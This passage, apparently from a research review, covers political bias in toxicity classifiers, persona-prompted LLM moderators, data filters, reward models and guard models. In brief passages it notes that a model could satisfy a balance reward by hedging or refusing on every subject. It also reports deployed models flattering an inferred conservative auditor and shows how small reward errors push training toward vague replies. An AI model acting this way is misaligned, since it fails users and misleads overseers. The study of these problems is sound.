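On average, people's predictions of what another political group would find offensive matched that group's views no better than their own opinions did. A developer who wanted to know what Republicans found offensive would have learned about as much by asking everyone else what they themselves found offensive as by asking them to predict Republicans' answers.

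It is unclear which group was worst at predicting. An early version of the paper by Weerasooriya and colleagues said it was Republicans, but Pandita and colleagues found that Democrats did worst. The differences are small, and Pandita and colleagues warn against taking their significance tests at face value because they ran so many. They still suggest that Independents can effectively approximate the views of both parties, which seems too optimistic when the best match in the table is 0.183. They also point out that outsiders may not notice coded attacks on a marginal group, in which case a pool made up mostly of Independents would be a poor choice.

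Researchers have given the same task to language models. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini classify political tweets as a person with a given party and personality would. Dutta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 15 examples of a political group's majority verdicts and had it predict others. On VOICED, the F1 was 0.62 for Democrats, 0.61 for Republicans and 0.56 for Independents, even after the researchers removed the raters who were hard to predict. Mistral-7B is a 2023 model, and today's models would probably do better. A developer would still need ratings from the group itself to check this, because several models could share a stereotype, as Democrats and Independents did.

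### Later audits

Classifiers built for different purposes still disagree. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on the same language-model outputs, and most pairs had a kappa below 0.20. The outputs were not specifically political.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared OpenAI's systems on material that its authors thought should need little or no moderation. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of responses, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Flagging a text and refusing to write one are different decisions, so the rates are not directly comparable. GPT-5 refused most often on abortion, while the moderation service most often flagged subjects that are sensitive in China.

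General language models that follow one written policy are more consistent. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the models usually gave the same label, and when they agreed, they tended to cite the same rules.

In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), 375 participants labelled comments on American news about LGBTQ+ people for supportive and other kinds of speech. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either agreed with Republicans. The study's language models agreed with each other more than raters of different parties did, but a model fine-tuned on Republicans' labels still reproduced some of those raters' opposition to including trans people. Researchers who looked only at the models' agreement would have underestimated how divided the raters were.

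The largest recent audit, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), found a mistake that many models share. It compared seven language models with crowd labels on comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that Detoxify was also trained on. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of all 1.25 million comments toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 27% of a 5% sample toxic. The crowd's majority vote labelled only 7.6% toxic.

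Much of the difference came from comments that addressed someone directly. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

All seven models had this bias. Even after Yue adjusted them to flag only as many comments as the crowd did, each flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none. If two of these models flag the same reply as toxic, the word "you" may have triggered both.

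Yue's evidence suggests that the models were not detecting hostility that the original raters missed, even though those raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Other raters who saw both comments called only 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Haiku was also much more likely to flag comments with several "you"s, even when no rater had found anything wrong with them.

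The bias is large enough to reverse a research finding. People use "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that arguments become more toxic as they go on.

High agreement with human labels would not rule out such a reversal. In an example from Yue, exactly 10% of comments are toxic at each of seven reply levels. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level when there is no rise. Yue proved that on the news comments, even a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 that flags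 as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

Of two real models, the one with the higher kappa was worse at measuring how toxicity changed with depth. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and Yue counted only the highest-rated 7.6% or so as toxic, Haiku's kappa with the crowd was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. But Gemma correctly showed toxicity falling with depth, while Haiku still showed it rising. The same kind of error could distort comparisons between political groups. If people say "you" more often when they argue with opponents than when they talk to allies, these models will exaggerate how toxic people are to the other side.

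## Experiments that change one element of the text or the instructions

When a classifier flags more comments about one party than about another, it may be biased, or the comments about that party may be nastier. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing test sentences that differ in only one element, such as the group being attacked. They can also keep the text the same and change the instructions, for example by telling a language model to judge as a conservative would.

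### The same insults aimed at 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used a template to build 1.34 million sentences. A typical hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named a group and added one of about 55 insults, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Each of the 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences. Seventeen of the groups were defined by ideology and 20 by race, and some of the group names were slurs.

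Only the name differs, so any gap between two groups' scores must come from the name. The sentences are artificial, though, and Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that their template leaves out coded language, subtle cultural references and new slang. Political speech often contains all three, so the gaps on real posts could be larger or smaller.

Fasching and Lelkes tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced. The table shows average scores for two of the groups, "woke people" (a mostly hostile name for progressives) and Christians. They do not discuss a figure for Mistral Large on Christians.

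| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

For identical attacks on "woke people", the systems' average scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. Much of this range arose because some systems give higher scores overall. Across all hostile sentences, the averages ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, the same as Mistral's average for attacks on "woke people".

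OpenAI's service was the most lenient of the seven on "woke people" but stricter on Christians than every other system in the table except Mistral's. A general difference in strictness can't explain both results.

### Definitions and mistakes

Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics. Their examples are race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, but not political belief. They gave the language models no definition because they wanted to find out what each model would treat as hate speech. A low score for an attack on "woke people" may therefore result from a policy that protects only some groups, though it would count as a miss under HateDay's broader definition.

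OpenAI's large gap between Christians and "woke people" is to be expected if its service protects religions but not political groups. Such a service might still flag an attack on "woke people" under another category, such as harassment or violence, but Fasching and Lelkes analysed only hate speech.

The averages for whole categories also fit this explanation. Across the seven systems, hostile sentences about ideological groups averaged 0.557, compared with 0.786 for racial groups and 0.737 for religious ones. Groups defined by education, which few policies protect, also averaged 0.557. But slurs raise scores by themselves, and every system averaged about 0.8 or higher when the sentence contained the most severe anti-Black slur. Some of the gap between race and ideology may therefore come from the slurs rather than from any rule about who deserves protection.

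Perspective's results are harder to explain by how it defines harm. It scores toxicity, and an insult can be rude whether or not a policy protects its target. Yet its average score was 0.508 for "woke people", 0.588 for Christians and 0.627 for Asian people. These gaps may remain from the false associations that Jigsaw tried to remove from earlier versions, or the annotators may have found insults to Asian people ruder.

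Comparing political opposites, such as progressives and conservatives, would be a better test for mistakes, because few written policies would protect only one side. Researchers could also give every system the same definition. Any disagreement that then disappeared would have come from differing definitions, and much of what remained would be error. *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, a study from Delft University of Technology, tested different definitions of hate speech on two models. The definitions generally moved the verdicts in the intended direction, which suggests that language models would at least partly follow a shared definition. Definitions from laws and platform policies worked better than those built from an academic framework.

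Fasching and Lelkes did not collect human judgements of their test sentences, so they measured inconsistency, not accuracy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they have since begun to compare the systems' judgements with people's perceptions of hate speech.

### From scores to verdicts

Average scores do not show how many sentences a system would flag. Mistral's moderation service flags a sentence when its score exceeds 0.629, and OpenAI's seems to do so at about 0.40. OpenAI's average for "woke people" was 0.417, close to that threshold, but its individual scores tended to be either high or low. If every sentence had scored either 0.05 or 0.95, an average of 0.417 would mean that the service flagged about 41% of them. Mistral's scores mostly lay close to their average, so its service would have flagged nearly all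 of the "woke people" sentences.

The general language models returned both a score and a verdict, which let Fasching and Lelkes estimate the score at which a model became more likely than not to call a sentence hateful. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for "woke people" and Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. They interpret such differences as possible bias.

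The thresholds are weaker evidence than the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a threshold of almost zero for the worst slurs because they called nearly every sentence with those slurs hateful, which left no real crossing point to estimate. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its threshold for them depends on which sentences it did score. Differences between thresholds would still matter to an operator who asks a language model for a score and applies one cut-off to every group, because the operator's decisions could differ from the model's own verdicts, and by more for some groups than for others.

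### Praise for unpopular groups

Some of the test sentences praised a group instead of attacking it. Mistral's moderation service gave praise of "alt-right members", supporters of a far-right movement, an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave it 0.000. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03.

Each result can follow from a reasonable policy. Mistral's verdict on the Klan fits a platform that bans praise for hateful movements, while OpenAI's fits one that bans only attacks on people, since "Klan members are great people" attacks nobody directly.

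Mistral's service did not treat all unpopular political groups alike, however. Praise for "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across the seven systems, so even if the other six had given it zero, Mistral's score could not have been much above 0.24, about a quarter of its score for alt-right members. People who regard the two groups as comparable factions would see this as political bias, while people who regard the alt-right as a hate movement like the Klan would see a correct distinction. The experiment shows that the group's name caused the difference, but people would have to agree on a policy before calling it an error.

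The classifiers usually gave low scores to praise for groups with ordinary names. Most averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1.

### Changing the speaker

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) varied the speaker instead of the target. They added a phrase such as "The Indian person said" to the start of 3,000 sentences from online forums. They tried five ethnicities and counted how often a model's verdict changed. GPT-4 Turbo, the most stable of the four models they tested in mid-2024, changed its verdict on about 2% of sentences. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, changed its verdict on 12% to 24%.

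Some of these changes may be correct, because the added phrase turns a statement into a quotation. The phrasing was the same for all five ethnicities, so the differences between them are better evidence of bias. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates for the most and least affected ethnicities differed by only half a percentage point. Ethnicity clearly mattered for Llama 3 8B, which changed its verdict on 24% of sentences with an African-American speaker and 12% with a Singaporean one.

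The researchers also had Llama 3 8B rewrite the sentences in dialects associated with the same groups. GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changed on 8% to 11% of them, but the rewriting often altered more than the dialect. One sentence about wanting to shoot children became a British complaint that "young whippersnappers" needed a "bashing". The verdict changed from hateful to not hateful, which may have been right, since the new sentence no longer contained the threat to shoot.

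Malik and colleagues did not test political identities, but their first method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could put "The Republican senator said" or "The Democratic senator said" in front of the same remark and compare the results.

### Judging as a left- or right-leaning person

A persona is a description of a person whom a language model is told to imitate. Labels from many groups of people are expensive, and Piot and Parapar (2026) explain in *From Self to Other* that some researchers have proposed models with demographic personas as a substitute. A model may also adapt to a person without being told to. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar point out in *Personalisation or Prejudice?* that commercial models now remember details about their users and may adjust their behaviour accordingly.

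In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of political personas. They began with 200,000 invented descriptions of people, such as schoolteachers, musicians and activists, and had each of six models answer a 62-question political test as each person. For each model, they chose 400 personas whose answers were politically extreme. The model then judged the same texts or memes while playing each of those personas.

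Personas barely changed accuracy on 10,000 general posts. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But its strictness varied by persona, and it flagged 367 of every 1,000 posts with a libertarian left-wing persona and 315 with an authoritarian right-wing one. The reported precision implies that, per 1,000 posts, the model caught about 21 more hateful posts with the left-wing personas and raised about 31 more false alarms. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

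The differences were larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the percentage of these posts that each model flagged when judging as left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Group under attack | Llama 3.1 8B: left / right | Qwen2.5 32B: left / right | Llama 3.1 70B: left / right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liberals | 66 / 48 | 54 / 37 | 70 / 51 |
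| Communists | 65 / 43 | 51 / 39 | 69 / 55 |
| Democrats | 55 / 42 | 50 / 44 | 65 / 49 |
| Left-wingers | 61 / 42 | 48 / 35 | 61 / 41 |
| Right-wingers | 57 / 43 | 44 / 50 | 63 / 76 |
| Republicans | 51 / 41 | 45 / 51 | 56 / 68 |
| Conservatives | 56 / 42 | 43 / 51 | 54 / 62 |

The smallest model was stricter when judging as a left-winger, whichever group was attacked. The two larger models were stricter about attacks on the persona's own side. Llama 3.1 70B flagged more attacks on Democrats when judging as a left-winger and more attacks on Republicans when judging as a right-winger. Civelli and colleagues suggest that this partisan bias grows with model size, though only the two Llama models allow a comparison within one family.

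Every political post in this test was hateful, so the results show which attacks a persona missed but not how often it would wrongly flag posts that weren't hateful. A right-wing persona might be better at recognising hate against Republicans, or it might flag any harsh remark about them. Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, said in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that models judged "criticism directed at their ideological in-group" more harshly. This claim goes beyond the evidence because the test contained no ordinary criticism.

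The comparison also does not show which side a model favours by default, because the political results include no figures for a model without a persona, which is how a moderation system normally runs. If left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 20 percentage points, the model without a persona could fall exactly between them or agree entirely with one side.

### A newer test with smaller effects

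*Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models from 2025. The study gave each model political personas in 300 combinations of wording and other prompt details. A single prompt can mislead. For example, on the same political test that Civelli and colleagues used, a model that always chose the first answer would seem strongly authoritarian.

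The personas changed the models' answers to the political test far more than their hate-speech verdicts. Across personas, the average probability of hate had a standard deviation of at most 0.13, which the researchers call modest compared with the differences between target groups. On average, the eight models had a 57% chance of ranking a hateful text above a harmless one when the texts were about women, and a 69% chance when they were about LGBTQ+ people.

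These two quantities are not comparable, though, because the first describes how strict a model is and the second describes how well it tells hateful texts from harmless ones. A change of 13 percentage points in the average probability could alter many verdicts if it moved texts across the threshold. The researchers also averaged the probabilities over all ten target groups, so if a persona made a model stricter about attacks on some groups and more lenient about others, the changes could cancel out. None of the groups was political, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that larger models defended their persona's side.

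In the same study, Gemma 3 27B without a persona caught 96% of hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people, but its precision implies that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. For texts about Christians, it caught 60% and flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. The texts were real posts, not templates, so those about one group may have been harder to classify than those about the other.

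### Whether a persona resembles anyone

Assigning a model a persona can change its verdicts without bringing them closer to those of the people the persona describes. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, took on four personas and judged whether 297 tweets about the 2020 US election were offensive. Verdicts under the far-right and progressive personas had correlations between −0.37 and 0.01, so a tweet judged offensive under one was, if anything, less likely to be judged offensive under the other. The verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a large model that does not reason before answering, hardly differed between personas.

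Real American partisans disagree less than the personas did. In the audit of news comments, every pair of political groups agreed more often than chance. The far-right persona was more extreme than an average Republican, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers did not compare the personas with people, even though five annotators had labelled each tweet.

The persona descriptions also gave away some of the answers. The profile of one moderate conservative said she "might label overtly vulgar or conspiratorial tweets as offensive". Following this hint shows that a model can carry out an instruction, but not that it knows how moderate conservatives judge tweets.

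Even personas with no political content can change most of a model's verdicts. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small models the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs test. On a set of about 20,000 offensive or hateful tweets, Qwen2.5 7B gave different verdicts for 63% under two personas that differed only in whether they relied on intuition or on concrete observation. With one of these personas, the model's scores always favoured calling the text hate speech.

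Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 people. Respondents of those two personality types labelled similar shares of 20 sample texts as hate speech, more than 60% in each case, whereas the model's labels differed greatly between the two types. The researchers conclude that personas affect language models more than personality affects people.

A study of political personas needs personas unrelated to politics for comparison. If changing "extravert" to "introvert" moved verdicts as much as changing left to right, the political result would mostly reflect the model's sensitivity to its prompt. Civelli and colleagues partly address this problem by averaging over many personas with different jobs and interests. For Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on political posts, average agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between personas from the same political corner and 0.41 between personas from different corners. Politics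 therefore affected the verdicts, but personas with similar politics still disagreed often.

### Models that resist personas

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. When given political personas, the ordinary models detected hate speech with a strict accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored models. The personas also influenced the ordinary models less. All the models had trouble with irony, which is a serious weakness for judging political speech. Their accuracy also varied widely between target groups.

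The size of the ordinary models' advantage is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), gave their accuracy as 78.7%, which made the advantage 14.6 percentage points, compared with 4.9 in the later version. The earlier version also described safety training as an ideological anchor that keeps verdicts in place, while the later one attributes the differences to the released models as a whole rather than to safety training alone. The later interpretation is more careful, because comparing two sets of finished models does not isolate the effect of safety training. That would require models that are identical except for safety training.

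Resistance to personas is useful to a platform that wants the same verdict however someone words the prompt, but it is a defect for a researcher who wants to simulate conservative annotators. A resistant model is not necessarily neutral, since it could ignore both left-wing and right-wing personas and still apply a standard that favours one side.

### Confidence in the verdicts

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models were so overconfident that their stated confidence was unreliable. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already reported poor calibration on implicit hate speech in older models. Two of the three models it tested, LLaMA-2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, also classified too many harmless texts as hateful.

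The probabilities a model assigns to "hateful" and "not hateful", which an operator could use instead of its stated confidence, can be just as misleading. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the spread of Gemma 3 27B's probabilities implies that it assigned its answers an average probability of more than 90%. Its precision and recall without a persona imply that it was right only 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the target group. Part of this overconfidence may come from a difference between the model's definition of hate speech and the annotators'.

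Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* ran each prompt five times on its reasoning models and discarded the result if the verdicts split three to two. This removed about 9% of results for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and 23% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Five runs are too few to find every doubtful case, because a model choosing at random between two verdicts would still give the same one at least four times in 37.5% of cases. More runs would expose more of these cases, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would still look certain.

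## Classifiers that filter, reward and monitor language models

A classifier error on a platform affects one post, but an error in filtering a language model's training data, or in rewarding its replies during training, can affect everything the model generates afterwards. Researchers have little direct evidence about how such errors affect political speech. They have studied filters mainly with text about gender, race and dialect, and reward models mainly with scores for general quality.

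### What a filter removes

A training-data filter scores each document or sentence in a collection and removes those that score above a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective this way, and they name Google and DeepMind among the developers that have reported doing so.

A filter can remove a small share of a collection overall but a large share of one kind of writing. Suppose a collection contains a million harmless political posts, of which 900,000 are calm and 100,000 are angry. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the calm posts and 30% of the angry ones removes only 3.9% of the total, but angry posts fall from 10% of the collection to 7.3%. If the developer lowers the threshold and the filter now flags 3% and 60%, angry posts fall to 4.4%, and a language model trained on what remains gets only 40,000 of the original 100,000 angry posts.

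*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on filtered data with an ordinary model by measuring their loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. The ordinary model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best.

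*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) tested several ways of making a language model less toxic. The treated models became much worse at predicting toxic tweets, as intended. They also became somewhat worse at predicting harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and worse at predicting harmless text that mentioned minorities or was in African American English. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the loss on ordinary tweets to dataset shift, because the techniques were trained on online comments and tested on text from Twitter.

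Neither study tested political text, and the models were far weaker than today's, so the sizes of these effects may be different for political speech and current models, but the mechanism is probably the same. If a filter flags party names or swearing about politicians, a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer examples of both.

### Political text that filters pass and guard models flag

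Developers may filter training data with one classifier and check the finished model's replies with another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026) compares four filters with three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The others are Dolma's small toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities that were banned for abuse. The guard models are Llama Guard 3 (2024), MD-Judge (2024) and Qwen3Guard (2025).

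Every sentence in the main analysis mentioned a gender or a place of origin, so this was not a sample of political speech, though it included some. Of these sentences, 257,210 passed every filter. Each guard model labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of those as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard put 22.8% of its flags under "politically sensitive topics". Applied to that range, 22.8% is roughly 900 to 2,500 sentences, less than 1% of those that passed the filters.

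Nobody built the training-data filters to detect political content, so letting it through was not a malfunction. But the filters and guard models follow different rules, so a language model can learn in training from political statements that a guard model later stops it from repeating.

One of the sentences accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. All four filters passed it, and all three guard models flagged it. One annotator thought removing it would lose a political point of view. The sentence expresses an opinion about immigration, but it also makes a factual claim, which a policy against false claims about public figures could reasonably cover.

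That annotator was one of two linguistics students who decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged. From the students' explanations, the researchers identified 54 sentences that the students would keep for their political viewpoint and 17 that they would remove for their political slant.

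These percentages are not error rates. The researchers chose many sentences because the filters and guard models disagreed on them, and such sentences are harder to judge than typical ones. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, whereas a guard model judges only whether the text is unsafe. The students agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

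### How training amplifies an error

When a classifier serves as a reward model, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, the classifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over thousands of rounds, even a small error in the scores can change how the language model writes.

Suppose a user asks a model to criticize a government's housing policy. One in five of the model's replies is vague, and the rest name the minister responsible and say what went wrong. All the replies are harmless, but the classifier has learned to associate politicians' names with toxicity, so it always rates the vague ones slightly better. The table shows what happens if a system generates several replies and keeps the one with the best score.

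| Replies generated | Chance that the system keeps a vague one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

The system keeps a specific reply only if all the replies are specific, so the chance that it keeps a vague one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for n replies. The size of the scoring error doesn't change this chance, so an error of 0.001 has the same effect as an error of 0.1.

Some training algorithms also enlarge small differences in reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a reward that combines a toxicity classifier's score with a measure of whether the rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. The algorithm takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average for its group of replies, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.97 and 0.98 become −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0.10 and 0.90.

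Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. If the reward for vague replies is 0.05 higher than for specific ones and β is 20, the odds of a vague reply rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the share of vague replies goes from 20% to 40%. If β is 100, the factor is about 148 and the share reaches 97%. The size of the error matters here, but a weak penalty can turn even a small error into a large change.

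The classifier's mistakes also matter more as training makes toxic replies rarer, because its precision falls. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, its precision is 64% when 100 in 1,000 replies are toxic, but only 7% when five are. At that point, further training mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless phrases that the classifier flags. This may be why Welbl and colleagues found that human raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores after strong measures to reduce toxicity.

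No published study appears to have trained a language model against a toxicity score and then tested how it handles left-wing and right-wing political requests. The closest is *UniDetox* (2025), which generated training text meant to make language models less toxic. It used a separate political classifier to label this text as left, right or centre, and concluded that its method can help neutralise politically biased content. This result describes the training text and doesn't show how a model trained on it would respond when asked to criticise a party. It also depends on whether the political classifier is valid for such text.

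### Political lean in reward models

More is known about preference reward models, which learn from people's choices between two replies. A high score means that people would probably prefer the reply, perhaps because it is accurate, clear or polite. Studies of these models can show that a reward may have a political lean nobody intended, but they can't show which way a toxicity score would lean, because toxicity classifiers measure something else.

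For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. They then scored these with three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider for the larger models, although their training data differed too.

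To test whether subjective preferences caused the lean, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023, and four datasets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Political material made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

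Wording could have caused this if, for example, false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but not on the other three, so wording probably does not explain most of the effect.

The lean also depended on the topic. In the researchers' regression for the three ordinary reward models, left-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about taxation scored about 0.1 points higher. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. Some left-leaning statements about climate may be better supported by evidence, in which case a model trained on facts should score them higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written more convincing statements for one side.

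*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the goals developers train for, such as harmlessness, already include moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. On this view, some of a reward model's political lean comes from the policy it applies, and would remain even if it applied that policy perfectly. This explanation is plausible for subjects such as discrimination, but it would not justify scoring the same insult differently when it is aimed at rival parties.

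*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models, studied in 2024, with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models' opinions were closest to those of people from the South with less formal education, and further from those of people with more extreme political views. This seems at first to contradict the left lean. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, also appear to be among the three that Fulay and colleagues tested.

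The two results may be compatible because they rest on different measurements. Elle converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how far these were from the percentages of people in each group who gave each answer. Suppose a question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and a model's rewards convert to 60% and 40%. The model is 10 points from a group that splits evenly and 30 points from a group in which 90% choose the left-leaning answer. Although it prefers the left-leaning answer, its percentages are closer to those of the evenly split group. For the same reason, reward models that spread their scores across answers may resemble less ideological groups.

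Elle tried three ways of prompting the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, and the effects on the models' opinions were small. An operator therefore can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will correct a reward model's lean.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

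Neither word belongs to a political party, so this is not evidence of a partisan lean. But it suggests that a filter's mistakes could also spread through reward models. If pretraining shapes a reward model's values, a filter that wrongly removes certain political texts before pretraining could affect those values, and the reward model would then influence other language models. Christian and colleagues did not test filters.

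A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model avoids such problems. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models and compared the results with published benchmark scores for the 24 that had them. Models with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). The study did not test for political views.

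Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found average bias scores near zero in models that avoided some stereotypes and favoured others. Averaging could hide political bias in the same way. A reward model that favoured the left on climate and the right on taxation might look neutral overall, yet push a language model in opposite directions on the two subjects.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six deployed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. A political lean in a reward model therefore does not necessarily become a fixed lean in the product.

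### Rewarding political balance

Developers can also make political balance part of the reward. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small language model from 2025, to treat matched subjects alike, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. One reward favoured balanced framing and another favoured direct, substantial answers.

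A model can satisfy the first reward by hedging or refusing on every subject, which is balanced but useless, and the second by writing enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the prompt requests. The researchers therefore trained on both rewards. For prompts about framing, they also multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that was not at all helpful received no reward.

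After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model scored 61.5% for consistent framing, up from 20.9%, and 95.1% for helpfulness, up from 51.6%. Both scores were higher than those of every leading model in the comparison, including GPT-5.5, which scored 38.0% and 76.3%. The trained model also valued the lives of people with different political orientations more equally, although the training had not directly targeted this.

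The experiment shows that a well-designed reward can change political behaviour without causing mass refusals. The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 afterwards, which is better than using one model for both. But both judges worked from the same list of manipulation techniques, which gave the trained model an advantage over models not trained on that list.

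Another weakness of Phan and colleagues' "helpfulness consistency" measure is that it only averages the helpfulness of individual answers. A model that scored 100% on left-wing subjects and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, the same as one that scored 75% on both.

### Guard models as monitors

Guard models that monitor replies often disagree about which to flag. The table shows the kappa for pairs of systems in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, including the filter that is just a list of sexual terms.

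| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |
| Qwen3Guard and the word list | 0.504 |
| MD-Judge and the word list | 0.498 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |
| Llama Guard and the word list | 0.249 |

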